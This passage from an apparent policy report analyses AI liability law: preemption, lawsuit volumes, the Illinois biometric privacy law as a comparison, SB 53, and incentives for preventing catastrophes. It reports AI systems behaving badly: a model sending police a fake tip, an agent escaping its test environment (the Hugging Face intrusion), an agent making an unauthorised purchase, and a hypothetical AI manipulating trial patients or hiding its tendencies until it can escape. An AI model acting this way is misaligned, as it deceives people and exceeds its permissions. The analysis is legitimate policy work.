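The developer would expect to pay about $1 million on the claim, before legal fees. Claimants can improve their odds by suing on several grounds, as Garcia did. If a court decides that the chatbot is not a product, the family can still argue negligence. A few appeals court decisions could resolve the first two points for everyone. Supporters of a narrow duty can fairly say that Congress should wait for those decisions, but companies may settle the cases most likely to produce them, as Character.AI and Google did.

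### The White House's preference for lawsuits

Senior Trump administration figures have argued that liability works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and fix any harm.

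The fake tip is a good test of the administration's argument. Suppose police had acted on such a tip and held a shop owner overnight. Knowingly making a false report is a crime, but it is hard to say what an AI agent knows, and the company did not intend to send the tip. The main US hacking law also requires intent, so it raises the same difficulty. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized Illinois's SB 3444, fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet no one would be legally responsible.

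Weil is right where the law requires intent, or where the developer took reasonable care and strict liability does not apply. But a careless developer can be liable to a stranger in negligence. If an agent operating a warehouse crane drops a crate on a passing courier, the courier's claim is much like one against a human operator's employer. The shop owner's claim would be harder to win, because a night in a cell may cause no physical injury.

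Proof is another difficulty. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes law professor Anat Lior, who compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer that something went wrong without examining the car's software. The same inference works for a crane accident, but less well for an agent that gave a company bad advice about a merger. It may also be unclear whether the developer or the business that used the agent should pay. Lior thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear most of the liability, with some falling on the companies that deploy their models. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that negligence law could still push companies to improve their testing, as it has in computer security, although accepted standards for AI are only beginning to emerge. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers liable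 for some harms even when they took reasonable care.

The White House's earlier proposal also fits badly with a policy of relying on lawsuits. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) explains that the White House's March 2026 framework for federal legislation recommended barring states from holding developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. The Fulcrum adds that the framework warned Congress against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. If Congress followed the framework, it could still leave consumer-protection law unchanged, but the widow in the Florida State case might lose her claim even if she could show that a careful developer would have refused to help the gunman.

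### Why preemption decides much of the dispute

Negligence, product liability and the statutes that the attorneys general are using against OpenAI are mostly state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can displace state law on a whole subject. A federal statute about catastrophes could therefore prevent people from suing over everyday harms, depending on its preemption clause.

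Suppose Congress required reasonable care against incidents that kill more than 50 people, and a flawed chatbot then contributed to three deaths. If the statute left state law in place, the families could still sue under it, and the federal duty would be an addition. If the statute instead barred states from enforcing any law on harm from AI models, the families would have no state claim, and the federal duty would not cover three deaths. The second version would leave people harmed in smaller incidents with less protection than they have now.

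A statute's exact words matter because courts have sometimes read preemption broadly. Congress barred states from imposing "requirements" on medical devices that differed from federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that this blocked ordinary injury suits over devices that federal regulators had approved, so a man whose heart catheter had burst lost his case. A clause preserving state lawsuits does not always save them. Federal car-safety law had such a clause, but in 2000 the Court still rejected a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer might make a similar argument if a federal agency approved its safeguards and a jury later found them careless. A drafter who wants to preserve those suits should say so expressly and add that federal approval does not prevent a finding of negligence.

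Congress has considered much wider preemption. In 2025, Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but dropped the plan after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. Goldman was unsure whether the moratorium would have affected suits like Garcia's, and said it would depend on the final wording.

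In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the order does not address liability for harm from AI products. The firm contrasts the order with the AI LEAD Act, which would override state law only where the two conflict.

During the Senate talks in September 2026, 20 organizations urged Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

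### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors, and it uses the same thresholds for catastrophic harm as SB 53. In return, for three years it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model.

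DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft defined development as what a developer does or directs before deployment. The draft preserved state laws of general applicability and laws that apply after deployment, so most of the claims in *Garcia* and *Raine* would have survived. A negligence suit may challenge what a developer did during training, but negligence law applies to everyone, not specifically to AI.

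| State law | Likely effect of the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the similar Illinois law | Displaced | They specifically regulate frontier developers |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Displaced | It regulates how companies develop models |
| California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content | Partly displaced | Trahan's office listed part of it |
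| Negligence, product liability and consumer protection | Preserved | They apply generally |
| Rules for companion chatbots | Preserved | They apply after deployment |
| A state liability law written only for AI design | Unclear | It targets AI, and design largely comes before deployment |

The last row matters to anyone who wants states to fill the gaps in existing law. Illinois's SB 3590 would let people sue over defective AI designs. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that under the federal bill, states could still regulate product liability but could not create AI-specific rules that in effect regulate model development. A developer could argue that the Illinois bill is such a rule. The state would reply that SB 3590 compensates people for injuries from a finished product and does not regulate how developers train models. A sentence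 in the federal bill preserving all civil liability for injuries would settle the argument.

The draft's preemption also covered the development of any model, while its main duties covered only catastrophic risks from large frontier developers. If a state had prohibited companies from testing hacking agents on internet-connected computers, the draft would probably have displaced that rule because testing comes before deployment. The federal framework might not have required anything similar for an agent that could steal $2 million but was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The state could still have sued under a general law after a theft, but it could not have enforced its own safety rule beforehand.

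Development is also hard to separate from deployment because companies keep changing models after release. If a company deploys a chatbot in March and retrains it in May to be more agreeable, a state might call the retraining a change to a deployed product, while the company might call it the development of a new model. The American Action Forum raises this problem and notes that most consumer tools run on top of frontier models, which further blurs the line between development and deployment.

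Obernolte and Trahan argued that people's protection should not depend on their zip code. A single set of audit rules would also spare developers from having to meet several states' requirements at once. Critics objected mainly to what states would lose. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

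Carson's description is accurate for state rules on development, but it would be misleading for everyday harm in general, because the draft left negligence and consumer-protection law in place. On Steinhauser's test, the draft did better on catastrophes than on matters such as training data. For catastrophes, it offered audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day. On training data, it displaced a California law that had little to do with catastrophe. The audits and the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has narrower preemption.

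## How the definition of harm affects the number of lawsuits

Opponents of a broad duty warn that it would lead to more lawsuits than courts can handle. Supporters reply that most injured people never sue. Both could be right about different kinds of harm. The number of lawsuits also depends on who may sue and how much they can win.

### How a wider definition multiplies claims

The expected number of suits against a developer each year is

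*N* × *r* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of people exposed to its model, *r* is the yearly rate of harm that the law counts, and *s* is the share of injured people who sue. A wider definition of harm raises *r*. It usually lowers *s*, because people with small losses seldom think a lawsuit is worth the trouble.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and each year kills or seriously injures 1 in 10 million of them, or 50 people. If a statute covers only these harms and 40 percent of them lead to a suit, the developer faces 20 suits a year. Now suppose the statute also covers distress and small financial losses, which affect 1 user in 10,000 each year, or 50,000 people. If 2 percent of them sue, the developer faces another 1,000 suits a year. In this example, the number of covered injuries grows about a thousandfold, but the number of suits grows only about fiftyfold because a smaller share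 of people with minor harms sue.

The result depends heavily on the 2 percent share, which nobody seems to have measured for AI injuries. The number of extra suits would be 50 at 0.1 percent and 5,000 at 10 percent.

A narrow duty would concentrate lawsuits in rare years. If a catastrophe injures 2,000 people once every 50 years and 80 percent of them sue, the courts would receive 1,600 suits in one year and none in the other 49. The average of 32 a year is more than the 20 suits over serious everyday injuries, but the developer might go bankrupt before most of the 1,600 claimants reached trial. If only the attorney general could enforce the duty, as under SB 1047, the same catastrophe might lead to a single suit under the statute, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

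In years without a catastrophe, families would still file many of the 20 suits over serious injuries under either kind of duty, because they can sue under ordinary law, as Megan Garcia and the Raines did without any AI statute. A broad duty would mainly add suits over distress and financial loss, which courts now often reject.

### Injury suits against AI developers to late 2026

No complete public count of injury suits against AI developers appears to exist. The largest group is in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI on one day in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. Early in 2026 a judge grouped these and other cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 suits in the original group, while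 National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. By December the group had grown to 33 suits.

Five settled cases against Character.AI and Google, and one federal suit by a business owner against OpenAI, bring the total to at least 39 private suits, though the true figure is probably higher. State attorneys general have filed at least ten more.

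Most of the known private suits concern death or serious psychological harm:

- **Suicide and self-harm.** A Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
- **Delusions.** A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, as Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes.
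- **Violence against other people.** Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, lists mass-casualty and stalking cases among its suits against AI companies. In one set of complaints, the plaintiffs allege that a future shooter opened a second account, continued the same conversations, and met no response from OpenAI.
- **Medical advice.** A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).
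- **Financial loss.** The business owner says he or she relied on defective confidentiality agreements, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026).

The small number of suits over money or mild distress fits the assumption that people rarely sue over small harms. But lawyers may also be turning away people with such claims because existing law gives them little chance of winning. A statute that removed the legal obstacle might therefore lead many people who now stay out of court to sue.

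The San Francisco group has grown to 33 suits in the about 16 months since the Raines filed theirs, or roughly 25 a year. That is close to the 20 in the hypothetical example, but it does not confirm the example's assumptions, because 20 suits could come from 50 injuries with 40 percent suing or from 2,000 injuries with 1 percent suing.

Grouping the cases reduces the work each one creates. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the original suits came from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, and all arose from one model, GPT-4o. A single judge can decide questions common to all of them, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and the plaintiffs can share the documents OpenAI hands over. Each family still has to prove that the chatbot caused its own relative's death. So ten times as many suits should create less than ten times as much work for the courts and the developer,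 provided the suits resemble each other. A thousand complaints, each about a different piece of bad advice, would be much harder to group.

The number of lawsuits can also understate how many people have a claim. Bernard and Hendrix report that private plaintiffs filed five complaints against OpenAI during the October week when the eight states sued, and that one was a proposed class action. A single class action over a $25 loss could represent millions of users.

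### The first year of SB 53

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have sued anyone or collected a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general enforces the law, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI denied the accusation, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires companies to do little more than choose a safety plan and be honest about it.

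The Hugging Face intrusion in July was a more serious test, but the state's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. According to Mission Local, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the same August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of penalties is therefore poor evidence that companies are following the law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated the intrusion, serving a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)) and suing in November. But the complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws have no casualty threshold, and they let the state seek an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. The complaint also alleges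 that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 penalizes this if the policies are part of a company's published framework, and California's unfair-competition law covers conduct that violates other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly.

This record fits the prediction that a narrow statute leads to few suits, but the narrow definition may not be the reason, because SB 53 also bars private suits, requires disclosure rather than safety, and has been in force for less than a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy, and a law with that purpose could succeed without many penalties. But California's choice in November suggests that coverage matters. The state was willing to sue the largest AI company over a loss of control, and it used laws that apply to harm of any size.

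### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The closest thing to an experiment comes from an unrelated field, biometric privacy. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and winners can recover lawyers' fees. Courts and legislators have since changed who can sue and for how much, while the basic consent rule has stayed the same.

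In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without proper consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not have to show actual injury beyond the violation of his rights. Before the ruling, plaintiffs filed fewer than five BIPA suits a year on average. They have filed at least 130 every year since, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements*.

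The ruling does not explain the whole increase. *Trend #3*, by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in class actions, reports about two filings a year through 2016 and a rise in 2017, two years before the decision. By then many employers had installed fingerprint time clocks, and lawyers had noticed the statute. An appeals court also ruled in December 2017 that claimants needed an actual injury, so some of the 2019 plaintiffs may have been waiting for the Supreme Court to reverse it.

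In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), an employee of the hamburger chain had to scan her fingerprint to use its computers, and the court held that each scan was a separate violation. Someone who scanned a finger four times a day for 200 days could therefore claim for 800 violations, or up to $800,000 instead of $1,000. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion, although the court noted that trial judges could award less.

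BIPA filings rose immediately after *Cothron*. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* compares the two months on either side of the decision. It also reports that filings of all kinds in the court that hears most BIPA class actions rose by only 2.8 percent, which suggests that the jump was not part of a general rise in lawsuits. Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #2* (2024) finds a much larger increase over a shorter period, using a count that includes federal cases. But two weeks before *Cothron*, the Illinois Supreme Court had given claimants five years to sue, so part of the increase probably came from older violations.

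In August 2024, Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) to limit each person to one recovery, no matter how many scans a company took. Plaintiffs filed 427 BIPA class actions in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a fall of about 65 percent, according to Duane Morris figures reported by Legal Newsline. A separate analysis reported by Mondaq (2025) found a 59 percent drop after the amendment.

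| Change in the law | Filings before | Filings after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rosenbach*, 2019: no actual injury needed | Fewer than 5 a year on average, 2009–2018 | At least 130 every year | Edgeworth Economics |
| *Cothron*, 2023: damages for every scan | 74 in two months | 122 in two months | Bloomberg Law |
| *Cothron*, second count | About 61 in seven weeks | 150 in seven weeks | Duane Morris |
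| Amendment, 2024: one recovery per person | 427 in 2024 | 150 in 2025 | Legal Newsline |

The rows come from different counts, so figures are comparable only within a row. For instance, Edgeworth's figure is at least 130 a year, while Duane Morris's count exceeds 300 in each year from 2019 to 2024.

The fall after 2024 also had more than one cause. Bloomberg Law's *Federal BIPA Complaints in Q1 Drop to Four-Year Low* (2024) reports that federal filings had already dropped to 13 in the first quarter of 2024, from a quarterly average of 22 the year before. Lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also pointed to other factors. Plaintiffs still filed more than 60 suits in the three and a half months after the governor signed the amendment, a pace of about 200 a year, according to Sidley Austin's *Biometric Litigation Risks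 Endure Even Post BIPA Amendment* (2024).

For much of this time, nobody knew whether the limit applied to pending cases. A federal appeals court decided in April 2026 that it did (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*). The law firm Benesch expects the ruling to reduce filings further by making cases less profitable, even though it leaves the right to sue unchanged.

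### Separating the harm from the money

People who cite BIPA as a warning about broad definitions of harm often fail to distinguish four features of the law: it has no injury requirement, allows private suits, sets fixed damages and allows the recovery of lawyers' fees. The law's history in Illinois helps to separate them.

From 2008, the statute allowed private suits and provided for fixed damages and fee recovery. Claimants filed about two suits a year for almost a decade, so these provisions were not enough by themselves to produce a large number of suits. *Rosenbach* then settled that a claimant needed no injury, which is the nearest equivalent to widening a definition of harm. The number of suits rose by far the most around the time of that ruling, but that rise is also the hardest to attribute to one cause.

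*Cothron* increased the size of awards and the 2024 amendment reduced it, but neither changed what counted as a violation or who could sue. Filings rose by at least 65 percent after *Cothron* and fell by roughly 65 percent after the amendment. This is better evidence because filings followed the change in the law in both directions. It suggests that a legislature can greatly reduce the number of suits by reducing awards, without excluding any kind of injury.

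Illinois offers no evidence on fee recovery because its fee rule never changed, but an example shows the likely effect. Suppose a user spends $3,000 on therapy after a chatbot encourages a delusion, and the case would take 40 hours at $400 an hour. A lawyer paid a third of the award would earn $1,000 for $16,000 of work and would decline. If a losing developer had to pay the user's lawyer, and the user had a 60 percent chance of winning, the expected fee would be $9,600, which is still too little for an ordinary case but might be enough for a strong one. A class action with a fixed award of $5,000 for each of 10,000 users would put $50 million at stake and attract many lawyers.

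To see how these choices combine for the hypothetical chatbot with 500 million users, assume that a fixed award raises the share of people who sue over small harms from 2 to 10 percent.

| Rule | Hypothetical suits a year |
|---|---|
| Private suits over deaths and serious injuries only | 20 |
| Private suits over distress and small losses as well | 1,020 |
| The same, with a fixed award for small harms | 5,020 |
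| All these harms, but only attorneys general may sue | A few |

The number of lawsuits can also depend on who may enforce the duty, which is important for drafters. A broad duty that only public officials can enforce, as in Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, could produce fewer suits than a duty limited to deaths and serious injuries that private people can enforce.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

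BIPA claims are unusually easy to prove. A company either got written consent before it scanned its workers' fingers or it didn't, and the answer is usually the same for the whole workforce. A person who blames a chatbot for months of distress has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, and the details differ from one user to the next, so judges will often refuse to let such people sue as a class. The AI LEAD Act also requires an injury, whereas *Rosenbach* removed that requirement for BIPA claims, and the Act seems to compensate individuals for their losses instead of giving them a fixed award. These differences would probably lead to fewer suits under a broad AI duty than under BIPA.

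In other respects, the comparison with BIPA may understate the number of lawsuits. BIPA protects people in one state and covers one kind of data, but a popular model has users in every state and can harm them in many ways. A flaw in one model can also injure many people in the same way, which makes a class action easier. For example, if an agent took $25 from each of several million accounts, bank records would show every loss, and the claims would be almost as uniform as those in the fingerprint cases.

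The number of suits is also a weak measure of how much a company owes. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook in a single BIPA case, which about 1.6 million people shared at roughly $400 each. Sidley Austin warned that, with awards limited to one per person, lawyers might look for companies with more potential claimants. If they do, filings could fall while the number of people in the remaining suits rises.

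### Lawsuits as a burden on small companies

A company that is sued has to pay lawyers even when it has done nothing wrong. If it costs $100,000 to get a weak case dismissed, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue will hardly notice, but one with $1 million will lose a tenth of its revenue. Small companies are also less likely to have lawyers on staff, or insurance that clearly covers a new kind of claim.

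Business groups say this happened in Illinois. *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*, in the manufacturers' trade publication TMA News, credits the 2024 amendment with relief for small and midsize firms and quotes Duane Morris on "mass litigation untethered from real harm". The complaint is somewhat justified where people sued over fingerprint clocks that had caused them no loss. But the article's figures cover defendants of all sizes, so they don't show how much of the burden fell on small firms. They also come from lawyers who defend companies in these cases.

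Large potential awards can force companies to settle regardless of the merits. Benesch notes that the amendment reduced plaintiffs' bargaining power and that more companies may now choose a trial. An AI developer facing thousands of distress claims might similarly settle them all for one lump sum, which would overpay people with weak claims and underpay those with strong ones. People with the most serious injuries could also wait longer. If a thousand small claims joined the 33 suits in San Francisco, one judge would have to handle them alongside the cases brought by families of people who died.

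These are reasons to limit small claims, but a catastrophe threshold is a crude way to do it. A legislature could exempt small developers, as SB 53 largely does, or require a minimum loss, such as $500, for individual suits and leave smaller losses to attorneys general. Either rule would remove many of the suits that worry small companies without stopping a family from suing over a child's death.

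### Lawsuits as compensation and as a source of information

Many people can be harmed even when few sue. In the hypothetical, 50,000 users suffer distress or small losses and 1,000 sue, so 49,000 bear the harm themselves. If the statute excluded those harms, all 50,000 would. Bonta similarly said, when he announced California's suit, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). Illinois had about two BIPA suits a year until 2016, but the later suits make it unlikely that nearly every company was getting proper consent in those years.

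Legal proceedings also reveal facts that companies would not otherwise publish. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier, and that they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked. A defendant can't limit a plaintiff's lawyers in this way. It can object to their questions, but a judge decides whether it has to answer.

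California's investigation led OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control. But according to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A single family will probably have even more difficulty getting information than the state did, though 33 families who share lawyers and documents may do better than one.

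However, much of the information never becomes public. Character.AI and Google settled before a trial, and companies often insist on confidentiality when they settle. The complaints are one-sided, and they overrepresent the kinds of injury lawyers advertise for. Even so, a cluster of complaints can be an early warning. The first San Francisco suits all concerned GPT-4o, so a regulator who read them would have known which model to examine.

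## Whether a broad duty helps or hinders the prevention of catastrophes

A developer that could be sued over everyday harms may adopt safeguards that also prevent catastrophes, or it may shift money and staff away from preventing catastrophes. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in AI companies, so the debate relies mostly on economic theory and on experience with insurance and nuclear power.

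### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 will treat it like a liability of $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses this example to explain why companies with too few assets take too little care. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on safety.

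Even a very rich AI developer could be in the utility's position. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model could cause a $1 trillion loss. It could reduce the yearly chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points by spending $200 million a year. This precaution would save society an expected 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year, five times its cost. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution would save it only 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year. It will not spend $200 million for that, and higher damages would not change its decision, because it already stands to lose everything it has.

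If the same precaution also spared the developer $180 million a year in payments for everyday harms, the total saving would be $230 million, and the developer would buy it. In general, the developer will buy a precaution that costs *C* if

*C* < Δ*p* × *A* + *S*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, *A* is the developer's assets, and *S* is the everyday liability that the precaution avoids. A broad duty increases *S*, but only for precautions that work against both kinds of harm. If a precaution prevents only catastrophes, *S* is zero, and no amount of everyday liability will persuade the developer to pay for it.

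Existing law already supplies part of *S*. If ordinary negligence claims accounted for $120 million of the $180 million, the developer would save $170 million without a broad statute and would still refuse to buy the precaution. The statute would add the other $60 million, which would be enough to make the developer buy it. If ordinary claims accounted for $160 million, the developer would buy the precaution even without the statute.

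*S* also measures what the developer pays, which may be much less than the harm. If injured people recovered only 30 percent of their losses, the precaution would have to prevent $600 million of everyday harm to save the developer $180 million. Since few people sue over small losses, a broad duty may do less to prevent catastrophes than it would if developers paid for all the everyday harm.

### How negligence changes the calculation

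The $50 million figure applies under strict liability. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the precaution reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, and a court would find the developer negligent only if it skipped the precaution. Buying the precaution would then eliminate the developer's entire expected payment of 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million, so the developer would buy it even if it faced no everyday claims.

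Shavell's model leaves out the requirement that a claimant in a negligence case prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Four out of five of these catastrophes would have happened even with the precaution. If courts could always tell which ones, the developer's saving would fall back to $50 million. They usually could not, so the saving is probably between $50 million and $250 million.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly for the reason Shavell gives. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release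 might help persuade a jury that the developer was careful. The AI LEAD Act contains both kinds of claim, and on this argument its negligence claims would do more to prevent catastrophes than its strict liability claim.

### Which precautions prevent both kinds of harm

Safeguards against small harms may be useless against large ones, and vice versa, though advocates of a broad duty often assume that the same precautions prevent both. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers alone control the design, training data, testing and safeguards behind both a chatbot's part in a child's death and a model's help with a biological weapon. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible for both, but it doesn't mean that the same safeguards would prevent both.

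| Precaution | Everyday harm it can prevent | Catastrophe it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring accounts for misuse | Fraud, stalking | Attacks on infrastructure, help with weapons |
| Testing agents in isolated environments | Deleted records, unauthorized purchases | Escape from the developer's control |
| Rapid shutdown | Bad advice after a faulty update | An attack by a runaway agent |
| Ordinary computer security | Leaks of customers' conversations | Some thefts of model weights |
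| Defenses against foreign intelligence services | Very little | Theft of weights by a hostile government |
| Removing dangerous virology from training data | Almost none | An engineered pandemic |
| Age checks and crisis referrals | Self-harm by teenagers | Almost none |

The overlap between preventing lesser harms and preventing catastrophes is greatest for agents. An agent that ignores a spending limit and one that breaks out of a test environment have both exceeded their permissions, so a developer that learns to prevent the first will probably learn something about preventing the second. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a failure to keep an agent inside its test environment.

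Monitoring for everyday harms overlaps only partly with monitoring for catastrophes. A developer can use the same logs, account controls and human reviewers to catch a fraud ring or someone planning to poison a city's water. But it has to build a separate detector for each danger, because a detector for false invoices will not flag a question about a pathogen. Liability for everyday harms could therefore lead a developer to fund the shared system while neglecting the biological detector.

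Some precautions against one harm make another harder to prevent. Deleting conversations after a week protects users from leaks, but it destroys the record a reviewer would need to notice someone preparing an attack over several months. A broad duty that covered privacy could push a developer toward deleting conversations early.

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua reach a compatible result using a mathematical model of products such as self-driving cars. When a company could not pay for an extreme accident, lawmakers can improve matters by making it pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. This discourages companies from giving AI too much autonomy. It also encourages research that reduces all the product's risks together, but does too little to encourage research aimed only at the extreme risk. In a later version, Chen and Hua add that regulation can encourage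 that research more effectively. Their result gives limited support to a broad duty, since most broad proposals would make developers pay only for the harm they cause.

### Small accidents as warnings

A minor accident can expose a safeguard that would also fail in a serious one. OpenAI designed safeguards to stop its Operator agent from spending money without permission, but the agent bought eggs for a reporter for $31.43 without asking. Haykel points out that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases. Nobody would sue over $31.43, but a thousand customers who each lost $3,000 might, and the risk of such a lawsuit would give the developer a reason to repair the safeguards before giving agents access to anything more dangerous.

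Publicity, like a lawsuit, sometimes gets a company to fix a dangerous product. In 2021, Amazon's Alexa told a child to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted charger. According to Haykel, Amazon quickly released an update after news outlets reported the story, without a court order. Lawsuits are more useful when the victims are obscure, the harm is embarrassing, or the company can wait for reporters to lose interest.

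Small cases also give judges practice in deciding what a careful developer would do. If a court ruled that a careful developer would have isolated an agent before testing it on a clinic's records, other developers could learn something about how to test a hacking agent. Under a duty that covered only catastrophes, courts would have few chances to work out such standards before a catastrophe happened.

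But liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that searches its records for conversations that ended in self-harm may find evidence that its chatbot caused deaths, and the families' lawyers can demand that evidence. If the company knew of the danger and did too little about it, it may owe punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for AI because society depends on developers to discover risks such as loss of control. A developer might also prefer to publish a model's weights because this could reduce its liability, since victims would have more trouble proving which model an attacker had used. Publishing the weights could also make misuse harder to stop.

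He suggests that a developer that loses a suit should pay extra if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. A drafter could attach either rule to a broad duty. Negligence law already creates much of the incentive not to look for harms, so the fair comparison is between a broad statute with such a rule and present law without one.

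### Weil's damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticized Illinois's SB 3444, wants courts to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the danger that a more capable system with the same tendency might hide it until it could do far more harm.

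The calculation is simple if the court knows the numbers. Let *m* be the number of successful near-miss suits for every catastrophe, *H* the cost of a catastrophe, and *A* the most that the developer could pay after one. To make the developer bear the full expected cost, each near miss should carry an extra award of

(*H* − *A*) / *m*.

If a developer worth $50 billion causes a $1 trillion loss, *H* − *A* is $950 billion. Each extra award would be $95 million if there were 10,000 near misses per catastrophe, and $950 million if there were 1,000. If there were only 10, each award would be $95 billion, which is more than the developer is worth, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

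Weil accepts this limit, writing in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the method would not work for disasters that give no warning. One of the dangers he worries about most, a model that behaves well until it can escape for good, might produce no near misses. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that developers might eliminate the warnings without doing much about the underlying danger. For example, a developer could train the trial-running system never to manipulate patients but leave its willingness to deceive in other settings untouched. Weil would therefore make the award depend on how closely the small harm was connected to the large one, so that a developer saved most by reducing both.

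A court probably could not determine *m*. Nobody knows whether there are 10 near misses like the Hugging Face intrusion for every catastrophe or 10,000, and the award would differ a thousandfold between the two. The threat of such an award would also give developers a strong reason to keep near misses secret.

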